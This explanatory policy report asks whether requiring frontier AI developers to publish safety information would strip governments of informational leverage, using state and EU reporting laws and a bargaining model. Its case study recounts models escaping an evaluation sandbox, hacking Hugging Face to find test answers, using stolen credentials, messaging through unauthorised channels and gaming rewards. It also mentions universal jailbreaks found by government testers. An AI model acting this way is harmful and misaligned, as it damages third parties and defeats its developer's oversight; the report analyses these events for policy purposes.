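# Would mandatory public disclosure remove governments' informational leverage over AI developers?

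## What AI developers must publish and what they report to governments in confidence

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. American state law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as whoever trains one. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

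AI developers know things about their models that outsiders do not. Some of this is capability information, such as how well a model hacks into computers, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, how likely the developer thinks it is to lose control of the model, or the fact that an unreleased model exists and outperforms everything on sale. The rest is incident information about things that have gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) or a test that got out of control. The two overlap because an incident is sometimes the best evidence of what a model can do.

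A law can require AI developers to disclose this information publicly or to report it to the government in confidence. Public disclosure lets anyone read it, including rivals, journalists and foreign governments. Under confidential reporting, the developer gives it to a government body that may not publish it, or that need not release it when a member of the public asks. A good deal of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from information that developers published voluntarily.

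Officials who hold information that nobody else outside a company has may be able to use it to get concessions from that company. This ability is called informational leverage here. One proposed remedy is to make developers publish the information, so that no official can gain by being the only outsider who knows it. Whether this would work depends on how much information would have to stay confidential anyway, and on how much of a government's power over a developer comes from information rather than from its legal powers, its control of security clearances and its budget. It also depends on what the law now requires developers to tell governments.

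### What the laws require

The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a developer that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public unless the episode also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule. Public companies, for example, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states have laws on notifying people whose personal data has leaked, but neither these laws nor the cybersecurity rule has much to do with what an AI model can do.

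Three states have filled part of the gap. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey describes their laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandated transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. All three laws depend on the concept of catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

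The laws also share a definition of the events that developers must report. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

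**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and is the only one of the three already in force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes two publication requirements. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks, including the risks of using their own models internally. Before deploying a new frontier model, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, with summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role. Developers may redact some passages, for instance to protect trade secrets.

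A summary of an assessment reveals much less than the test results behind it, and the legislature dropped a requirement to disclose testing that had been in SB 1047, the earlier, broader bill that Newsom vetoed. Compliance is also already in dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control.

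SB 53 sets out its confidential reporting rules in a separate section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the office must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

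The incident reports and the internal-use summaries are both exempt from the California Public Records Act. However, the emergency office or the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They may also share reports from whistleblowers who work on a developer's safety staff in the same way. The provision does not mention internal-use summaries.

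From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Very few companies meet the law's thresholds, and a reader who follows the news could probably guess which of them had which incident, so the report will have to be fairly vague to keep them anonymous.

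New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. As in California, large developers must publish a framework and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports, but the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, an incident report has the same four components as California's. Incident reports go to the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which the amended act authorises to pass them on, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*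 (2026).

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Large developers must also send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The incident reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The anonymised annual reports begin in 2029, two years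 after California's.

Illinois adds an audit requirement. Each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor, who may see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They may request access to the report, but the act allows the company to keep its redactions when they do. The state therefore starts with about as much information on the auditor's findings as the public has.

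**The European Union.** The EU AI Act relies more on reporting to the regulator. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summarised versions where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The act binds officials to confidentiality, but Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with authorities in non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that European officials may soon hold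 information that would be useful to public safety in the United States. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, see signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models that centres on developers writing and publishing safety frameworks.

| Law | What developers publish | What they give an authority | Deadline | Who may pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Framework (large developers); transparency report with each new model | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments (large developers) | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency office or attorney general: incident reports only, to the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies |
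| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework (large developers); transparency report with each new model | Incident reports | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services: incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Framework and redacted audit report (large developers); transparency report with each new model | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments (large developers) | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Summaries: every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Audit: publication within 30 days | Emergency agency or attorney general: incident reports only, to the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies |
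| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summarised framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Serious incident reports; full framework and model reports | Incidents: "without undue delay" | Commission and member states, to foreign authorities under confidentiality agreements |

The internal-use summaries are probably the most interesting entry in the table for the question of leverage. In the three states, publication duties apply when a company deploys a model, which the Illinois act defines as making it available to a third party for use. A model kept in-house therefore never triggers a transparency report. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies tend to have their most capable models in-house first and may run them with fewer safeguards. An official who reads the quarterly summary may thus learn of a risk that no published document covers, but would have trouble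 doing much with that information because the provisions on sharing reports exclude the summaries. Arnold and Llerena consider this exclusion a mistake and complain of important information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

### The Hugging Face breach

The first serious test of these arrangements came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 difficult tasks called ExploitGym. To see the most the models could do, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing dangerous cyber work. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. Without being told to, the models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, to look for the answers to the tasks. Most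 of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and announced its involvement the next day.

That first statement, which OpenAI (2026) later extended with two updates, gave a general account of the breach in a few pages and listed the company's immediate responses. Many people were unsatisfied. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asking the company to "share far more details of what happened". By July 29, Fortune (2026) had access to a 23-page report from Hugging Face, to which OpenAI had contributed,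 and a seven-point update from OpenAI. The update disclosed, among other things, that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other companies' services.

The full account came on August 26, when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced a technical report and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. OpenAI traced the behaviour to four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, refusing to give up on tasks that looked impossible, communicating through channels the company had not authorised, and taking on goals from one another. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. The company also published facts that reflect poorly on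 it, including that one internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May and that the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report any of this. Only California's law, SB 53, was in force, and it requires a report only if the breach fits one of four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth concerns deception, and Arnold and Llerena analyze it element by element in an article written before the August report.

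- *Did the models use deceptive techniques against their developer?* Perhaps. They tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers after getting around its restrictions. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and the facts public in July did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
- *Did it happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour?* Arguably yes. The company was running an evaluation, but one designed to elicit hacking on a set task in a controlled environment. It had not planned for an attack on a real company.
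- *Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?* This is the hardest to meet. The damage was limited, and it is a long way from there to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses.

The August account helps the case for deception somewhat. It describes agents that passed messages through side channels and recognised in their own reasoning that their actions were "arguably unauthorized", though working around a rule is still different from hiding the workaround. On catastrophic risk, OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", and the statutory definition includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. Both fairly describe what happened, but the breach fell far short of the required scale, so a lawyer could argue either way.

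*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) treats the question as settled and reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law after the breach, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Suppose, though, that the duty had applied. California's form asks for four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer could fill that in with a paragraph. Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know instead, and hardly any of it would have to appear:

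- how hard the sandbox was to escape, and whether OpenAI had secured it adequately;
- what instructions and incentives the models had;
- how the models differed from the versions the public uses;
- how long the company took to detect the breach, to stop it and to warn those affected;
- whether it had seen anything similar before;
- when and how it planned to start using the models again.

A state could also have received its confidential report on time and learned nothing from it that was not already public. Counting from OpenAI's alert on July 19, a 15-day deadline runs to August 3, nearly two weeks after the company's public statement and several days after Hugging Face's 23-page document. If New York's or Illinois's law had been in force, even its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 22 at the earliest, a day after OpenAI's statement.

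### How much governments learn this way

At least under the state laws, governments receive few confidential incident reports and may well receive none, although concern about informational leverage usually assumes that officials hold information nobody else has seen. Most kinds of reportable incident require that somebody was hurt, and an accident on that scale would be hard to keep out of the news. Developers also cannot report what they have not noticed, whatever the rules require. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI did not connect its own models to the attack until July 20, four days after the victim had gone public.

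California's attorney general evidently wanted more information than the state had received. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported that the attorney general had demanded information from the company. In November, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), the attorney general sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the breach. Subpoenas also gather evidence for a case, so this one does not prove that the state was uninformed. But a government that already had a complete confidential account seems unlikely to have needed to start with a subpoena.

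One case is weak evidence, and this one was unusual because an outside victim published early and in detail, and the developer was under heavy pressure to do the same. If the models had escaped the sandbox but stayed within OpenAI's own network, there might have been no public statement, and probably no mandatory report either. Officials would then have known as little as the public, which would have been bad for safety but would have given no one any leverage.

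Governments also have sources of information that these statutes do not cover. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests such models directly. OpenAI cited the institute's results on GPT-5.6 Sol in its July statement. Officials who test a model before release can learn far more about it than they would from a four-item form. If any government knows much more than the public, that advantage most likely comes from these reviews and tests and, to a lesser extent, from the internal-use summaries.

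The balance could shift, since many people who want to repair the reporting laws want governments to receive more information. Merken and Scarcella note that a bill before Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy, and want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold for reports, extend them to unreleased models, and give agencies the power to investigate. They want more of the results made public where that is safe, but also clear confidentiality rules so that companies can trust the state with what they hand over. A law of that kind would give officials much more information, most of which could be unavailable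 to anyone else outside the company.

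## What informational leverage is and what it depends on

Suppose an official reads in a confidential summary that a company's unreleased model has learned to hide from the company's own monitoring. The company is about to raise money, and its investors don't know about the problem. This gives the official informational leverage. If the official asks the company to stop opposing a bill, the company has a reason to agree, even without a threat, if it suspects that the official will otherwise reveal the problem. It would not have that reason if its investors had read the same summary.

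The official could equally ask the company to keep the model switched off until the monitoring works, which would benefit the public. Both requests rely on informational leverage, because the official's power comes from knowing something other outsiders do not.

One way to check whether a concession came from informational leverage is to ask whether the company would still have made it if every other outsider had learned the same facts on the same day as the government. If so, the company had some other reason to concede.

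Governments often have leverage because of their legal authority. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Leveraging* (2016) describes how a regulator that acts as a gatekeeper, for instance over mergers, can win concessions it might not otherwise get. Its position is just as strong if every fact about the merger is public. Buying power doesn't depend on secrecy either. A defence ministry that attaches conditions to a large contract gets its way because the company wants the money.

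Knowledge that the developer lacks is harder to distinguish from informational leverage, because it is also private information that a government holds. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Until the testers reported a flaw, the company did not know about it, so no disclosure law could have made the company publish it. Once they reported it, the government and the company shared a secret, and informational leverage became possible. In these cases the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters, as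 the testing was meant to help them do.

### Four advantages a government may have

A government can be better informed than the public in four ways:

- Exclusive access means being the only party outside the developer that holds a piece of information.
- Early access means holding information, or a model, before the public does.
- Deeper access means seeing the raw test data, or the model itself, where the public sees a summary.
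- Better interpretation means getting more out of the same document, for instance by comparing it with classified intelligence.

Exclusive access is sometimes deliberate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts that Governor Newsom convened, recommends publishing a good deal, on the grounds that companies lose little by disclosing what their competitors already know. But according to the report, companies can also give the government sensitive commercial information that is hard to publish, with little risk as long as the government keeps it secure. That may well be sensible, but it makes the government the only outsider with the information. If a developer publishes information, the government no longer has exclusive access to it.

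Leverage from early access is harder to remove. If the government reads a report in March and the public reads it in September, officials are the only outsiders who know its contents for six months. Publication in September ends that advantage but cannot undo a concession the company made in June. To equalise access, a law would have to make developers publish at the same time as they report to the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* warns of a long gap of this kind, in which only AI companies and perhaps the top of the American government might know about highly capable future systems. It calls this a power imbalance at odds with a republican form of government. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* goes furthest in trying to close the gap. Its favoured proposal would let the public see almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments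 and training runs immediately.

A rule as broad as that would also narrow the difference in depth. Existing laws would not, because they mostly require developers to publish summaries. Even raw test results are a poor substitute for the model, since readers can't follow up on a strange answer the way a tester with several weeks to question the model can. Publication can therefore only partly equalise deeper access, unless the developer also releases the model.

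Publication cannot give all readers the same ability to interpret a report. If a report states that a model is fairly good at attacking a certain kind of industrial controller, anyone can read that, but an intelligence agency may be the only reader that knows a hostile state is preparing to attack those controllers. The developer cannot publish that context because it does not have it.

### The comparison with blackmail

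Leverage depends most on exclusive access, and the legal theory of blackmail helps explain why. Blackmail is usually a threat to reveal embarrassing information unless the victim pays. It puzzles legal theorists because revealing the information is often legal and asking for money is legal, yet combining the two is a crime. Berman's *Blackmail* (2011) reviews the many attempts to explain this, including James Lindgren's influential article "Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail" (1984).

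Lindgren's explanation is that blackmail involves three parties. For example, an acquaintance discovers that a man is having an affair and demands $10,000 to keep quiet. The man fears his wife's reaction. She might divorce him if she knew, and that possibility would give her some power over him. The acquaintance has no stake in the marriage but makes money by hiding the affair from her. As Lindgren puts it in a passage Berman quotes, the acquaintance is negotiating with "someone else's leverage or bargaining chips".

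A developer can be in the same position as the husband, fearing that customers will leave, investors will sell or legislators will pass a stricter law. An official who stays quiet in return for a concession is exploiting how these people would react if they knew. Publication gives them the information, so they can react for themselves and the official can no longer trade silence for a concession. The idea can reasonably be applied to officials, since Lindgren later argued that one principle underlies bribery, blackmail and extortion by public officials.

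Berman objects that Lindgren never explains why it should be unlawful to use someone else's leverage for gain. If the bargaining chips belong to the wife, an acquaintance who says nothing also wastes them, and nobody thinks that should be a crime. Lindgren has conceded that the moral basis of the account is unclear. This is a serious problem for a theory of criminal law, but it matters less here, because the question is how the pressure works and what would relieve it, and Berman accepts that Lindgren's description is roughly accurate.

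The libertarian writer Walter Block makes a more troublesome objection, explained on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), that the third party often has no right to the information. For example, rivals would welcome a developer's trade secrets, so an official who could leak them would have some power over the developer. Publishing the secrets would end that power, but only by doing the damage the developer feared, and it would benefit people who have no right to the information.

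The comparison between a regulator and Lindgren's blackmailer is imperfect. The blackmailer acts for personal gain, whereas a regulator is supposed to act for the same public whose reaction the developer fears. When a regulator uses a confidential report to insist on a safety fix, it bargains with the public's leverage on the public's behalf, much as a lawyer does for a client. The comparison fits better when the official wants something that doesn't benefit the public, such as political support.

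The other difference is that the acquaintance may legally tell the wife, while an official is often forbidden to tell anyone. Berman reserves "blackmail" for threats to do something permissible and uses "extortion" for threats to do something impermissible. By that standard, a European official's hint at leaking a confidential incident report would be closer to extortion, while a California official's hint at sending one to the legislature, which the law allows in some circumstances, would be closer to blackmail.

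### A simple model

A secret is rarely a government's only source of leverage. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes threats as a game in which the victim chooses whether to resist or comply and the threatener chooses whether to accept that response or punish it. A similar small model shows how information combines with a government's other means of punishment.

Suppose that a government makes a demand that would cost a developer K to meet. The developer yields if its expected loss from refusing, L, is greater than K, where

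L = Σ (x · q · h) + C + P

The sum runs over the items of information that the government holds. For each item:

- h is the loss to the developer if the government uses the item against it;
- q is the chance that the government does so if the developer refuses;
- x, which lies between 0 and 1, is how far the harm depends on the state's exclusive access. It is 1 if only the state could cause the harm, and 0 once the item is public.

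C is the developer's expected cost from the government's compulsory powers, which are its legal powers to demand information or action and to penalise a company that refuses. P is the expected cost of lost contracts.

In an invented example, the government holds three items, which would cost the developer 100, 60 and 40. For each item, x is 1 and q is 0.3, so the information adds 30 + 18 + 12 = 60 to the expected loss from refusing. C is 20, P is 50, and meeting the demand would cost 80.

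| Items published | Information term | L with P = 50 | Does the developer yield? | L with P = 90 | Does the developer yield? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 130 | Yes | 170 | Yes |
| The first | 30 | 100 | Yes | 140 | Yes |
| The first and second | 12 | 82 | Yes | 122 | Yes |
| All three | 0 | 70 | No | 110 | Yes |

With P at 50, publishing the most damaging item halves the information term, but only full publication changes the outcome. With P at 90, even full publication doesn't change the outcome, because the developer would yield just to keep its contracts.

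More generally, full publication protects the developer only against demands of intermediate cost. In the first version of the example, these are demands that cost at least 70 but less than 130. The government can win any demand below that range even if everything is public, and it cannot win one above it, whatever it knows. The width of the range depends on the information, and its lower end depends on the government's other powers.

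Residual leverage is the pressure a government can still apply after everything that can be published has been. In the example, it is C + P, or 70, if the developer can publish all three items. If the third item, the least damaging, is too dangerous to publish, it still adds 12, so residual leverage is 82 and the developer still yields. A small amount of justified secrecy can therefore be enough to keep the developer yielding to a demand when the government's other powers are already close to sufficient.

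### Where the model is too simple

There is some reason to doubt the value of q. Ellsberg notes that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes threats hard to believe. The threatener therefore has to make the threat credible, for example by making an irrevocable commitment or appearing irrational. In the analysis in Shavell and Spier's *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002), threateners who cannot commit themselves at all extract nothing if carrying out the threat would leave them worse off.

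A government that leaked a confidential report might break its own law and would discourage other companies from cooperating with voluntary testing. In the example, if q is 0.05 or less, the developer refuses even when nothing is published. A government that reliably keeps its promises of confidentiality may therefore have too little informational leverage to matter, and publication would remove little. But q is the developer's estimate, and it may be high if the developer has seen officials leak selectively or punish a competitor.

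A demand is usually followed by others. Shavell and Spier find that when carrying out a threat would benefit the person making it, the outcome depends on whether the threat can be repeated after the victim has paid. If the game has a fixed end, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If it goes on indefinitely, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the prospect of more keeps the threatener quiet. Governments and frontier developers are closer to the indefinite case. Each new model also brings new secrets, so publishing what the government knows about the last model doesn't disclose the secrets of the next. But a developer that expects further demands should count them among the consequences of giving in, which makes K larger than it looks.

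The information may come out even if the developer yields. Political scientists have studied this problem as *kompromat*, the Russian word for compromising material collected to control someone. Hübert and Little (2021), in *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, point out that such material can leak by accident, or because its holder wrongly believes that the other side has broken the deal. If each item in the example has a 0.1 chance of coming out even when the developer yields, refusing raises the risk by only 0.2, and the information term falls from 60 to 40. Publishing the first two items would now be enough, since it would bring the total down to 78.

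The size of h depends on how outsiders react. The model of political blackmail in Nalepa and Sonin's *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?* (2022) requires voters to react to a revelation, because otherwise the politician could ignore the threat. Reactions can also wear off. Hübert and Little cite research on Russian election campaigns in the 1990s, which used compromising material so often that voters came to ignore all but the most scandalous revelations. If developers had to publish every worrying test result, readers might likewise get used to them, which would weaken both informational leverage and public accountability.

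#### Information and legal powers

Private information can make compulsory powers more effective, although the formula adds C to the information term as if the two were independent. For example, an investigator who has read an incident report knows which documents to demand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses monitoring through features built into AI chips, and warns that a government body running such a system could have extensive information about companies and perhaps also control which AI activities go ahead.

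Ukraine after independence is an extreme example of combining compromising information with selective enforcement. Riabchuk's *Peculiar strength of a «weak state»* (2018) describes a "blackmail state" that relied on corruption, compromising files and selective application of the law. According to openDemocracy, businessmen were pressured to give the authorities money and political support, or to testify against the authorities' opponents. A file gives an official more leverage if the official can also decide whether to prosecute. Courts and the press make this much harder for American and European regulators, though the reason for combining the two would be the same.

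A government keeps the knowledge it has gained after the information is published. If that knowledge raises C from 20 to 35, full publication leaves L at 85 and the developer still yields. But publication may also reduce leverage, because an agency may find it hard to drop a case quietly in return for a favour once the facts are public. A penalty that the developer will face whether or not it yields gives it no reason to yield, so that part of C would no longer count.

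#### What publication costs the developer

After communism fell in Poland, many former secret police officers kept files on people who had informed for them. The interior minister estimated in 1996 that about a third of the 25,000 retired officers had such material, and believed that lustration, the official exposure of former collaborators, "would demobilize this bomb". In Nalepa and Sonin's model, forced disclosure does make blackmail impossible, as the minister believed, but it does so by forcing the compromised politician out. They also find that an incumbent with nothing to hide may still prefer secrecy, because an opponent whom voters suspect is easier to beat, so some of the people with the power to end the secrecy may gain from keeping it.

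A disclosure law affects a developer much as lustration affects a politician. In the example with P at 50, a developer whose secrets stay secret yields and loses 80. If it has to publish all three items, it loses 200 at once, then refuses the demand and expects to lose another 70, for a total of 270. Routine publication would probably do less harm than a hostile leak, but even if it did only half as much, the developer would lose 170. Publication takes from the state only the choice of whether, when and to whom the information comes out. Much of the developer's loss would come from customers and investors acting on true information, which is the purpose of a disclosure law. Still, a company that resents official pressure may rationally prefer that pressure to publication.

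## The argument that publication removes the government's advantage

The argument that publication would end informational leverage has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Part of the government's hold over frontier developers comes from knowing things about them that other outsiders do not know.
2. If the law makes developers publish this information, everyone has it.
3. Once everyone has a piece of information, nobody can use it selectively. An official can no longer offer to keep it quiet, threaten to release it or pass it only to the company's opponents.
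4. Therefore that part of the government's hold disappears.

This argument is a reconstruction, because no single author makes all of it. The writers who come closest mostly want disclosure for other reasons.

The premises support the conclusion that publication shrinks one source of the government's leverage, to the extent that developers publish what officials know. A stronger conclusion would be that publication neutralises the government's leverage, so a developer with no secrets left can safely refuse whatever officials ask. The premises don't establish this, because they concern only part of that leverage. The stronger conclusion also requires that developers can publish everything officials know, that they can publish it as soon as they report it to the government, and that a government without secret information about them has little else to threaten them with.

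Such a government would still have leverage from its legal powers and contracts, so the claim that it has little else to threaten with is hard to believe. Even if only the weak version of the argument holds, publication would still be useful because it would let a developer refuse some moderately burdensome demands.

### Who defends which premise

Publication itself has plenty of defenders. In the Foundation for American Innovation article, from October 2024, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed four measures. The two had disagreed about California's vetoed SB 1047 and were looking for steps that both could support:

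- When a developer first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, the public learns that this has happened, but not how the developer did it.
- Developers publish the documents that describe the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- Developers publish their safety cases, which explain why a model will follow those principles, or at least why it won't cause a catastrophe. They may redact sensitive passages.
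- The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks.

Ball and Kokotajlo are concerned about a power imbalance between the public and insiders, who include both officials and developers. The article does not discuss officials using what they know against a developer. It gives a good reason to distrust exclusive access, but it does not support the claim that such access gives the government leverage over companies.

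Their first measure would greatly reduce early access, since the public would learn of a capability at about the same time as the company. However, they would also let the federal government's AI Safety Institute make the announcement without naming the company, so the institute would know which developer had the new capability and the public would not. Publishing the safety cases would inform the public without creating a similar secret. It also would not give the government another legal power, because the cases would not need a regulator's approval.

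*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommends that transparency begin with requirements on companies to publish information about their systems. According to the report, this would improve accountability, competition and public trust, and help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better decisions. The report also recommends collecting reports of harm that models cause after release, partly so that agencies can use the authority they already have and find out where they need more, which would make the government's legal powers more effective. None of the report's eight principles presents disclosure as a way to protect companies from officials.

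A blog post by CSET, the Georgetown University centre, comes somewhat closer to this argument. It says the public should know who has access to frontier capabilities, especially ones such as hacking and military strategy that "could assist individuals in consolidating power". Those individuals could be officials as easily as executives, so public knowledge of capabilities could also serve as a check on the state. The post accepts that the US government may want some ambiguity about frontier capabilities, at least temporarily, while policymakers work out a response. But it also says there are strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information, because civil society could respond to it and too much government secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries.

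This literature offers the least support for the premise that officials know important things that other outsiders do not. Most of these writers think governments know too little. CSET points out that the US government helped fund and develop earlier technologies but has relatively little insight into frontier AI. The premise is probably true of the few agencies in Washington and London that test unreleased models, but probably not of governments in general.

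### The case for telling governments more than the public

Some specialists would deliberately give governments more information than anyone else. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, a group of ten that included three people from Google DeepMind, propose a system with different recipients for different kinds of information:

- **Development and deployment.** Only governments receive descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, including the model's architecture, the computing power, the data and the training objectives.
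- **Risks and harms.** Governments, participating developers and independent experts all receive the results of safety evaluations, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and reports of incidents and near misses.
- **Mitigations.** The same three groups receive explanations of safeguards, security standards and internal review.

No category of information goes to the general public. Developers receive information only if they contribute their own, which rewards participation and prevents free-riding. They do not receive one another's commercially sensitive development plans. Kolt and colleagues compare the government to aviation regulators, who may inspect new aircraft technologies, and to financial regulators, who have privileged access to new products. They want governments to have enough detail to act. For instance, if a developer reports that a model has new biological capabilities, national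 security experts could propose further tests.

This arrangement would give the government exclusive access to some of the trade secrets that developers least want their rivals to see. The risk reports give an official less leverage, because an offer to keep quiet about a dangerous capability means little when outside experts and competitors have read the same report. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the categories is blurred. A new alignment technique (a method of getting a model to behave as its developer intends) may be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage, and they leave open who should receive it.

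They do address the danger of misuse, by saying that the agency that receives the reports should be independent and have "incentives and motivation to systematically and impartially execute policy responses". An agency like that would not trade its silence for political support. Concern about informational leverage is mostly about agencies that don't meet this condition, or that meet it under one administration but not the next.

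Another reason to keep reports confidential is to encourage candour. CSET notes that companies may hesitate to report incidents for fear of damaging their reputations, and a developer that expects the public to read every report has an incentive to disclose as little as the law allows. It is unclear how much this would reduce what governments learn about frontier AI.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare now for regulation that may prove necessary later, because competent institutions take a long time to build. They recommend reporting requirements that let officials develop expertise in securely collecting, analysing and sharing information about frontier systems. Officials could also learn from published reports, but if they saw nothing else, they would get no practice with material too sensitive to publish, and they may need that practice in an emergency.

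A law can combine the two approaches by requiring developers to publish a summary and give the details to an agency. Everyone would probably learn more than under either approach alone, but the agency would still have details that the public doesn't.

### What one press release is worth

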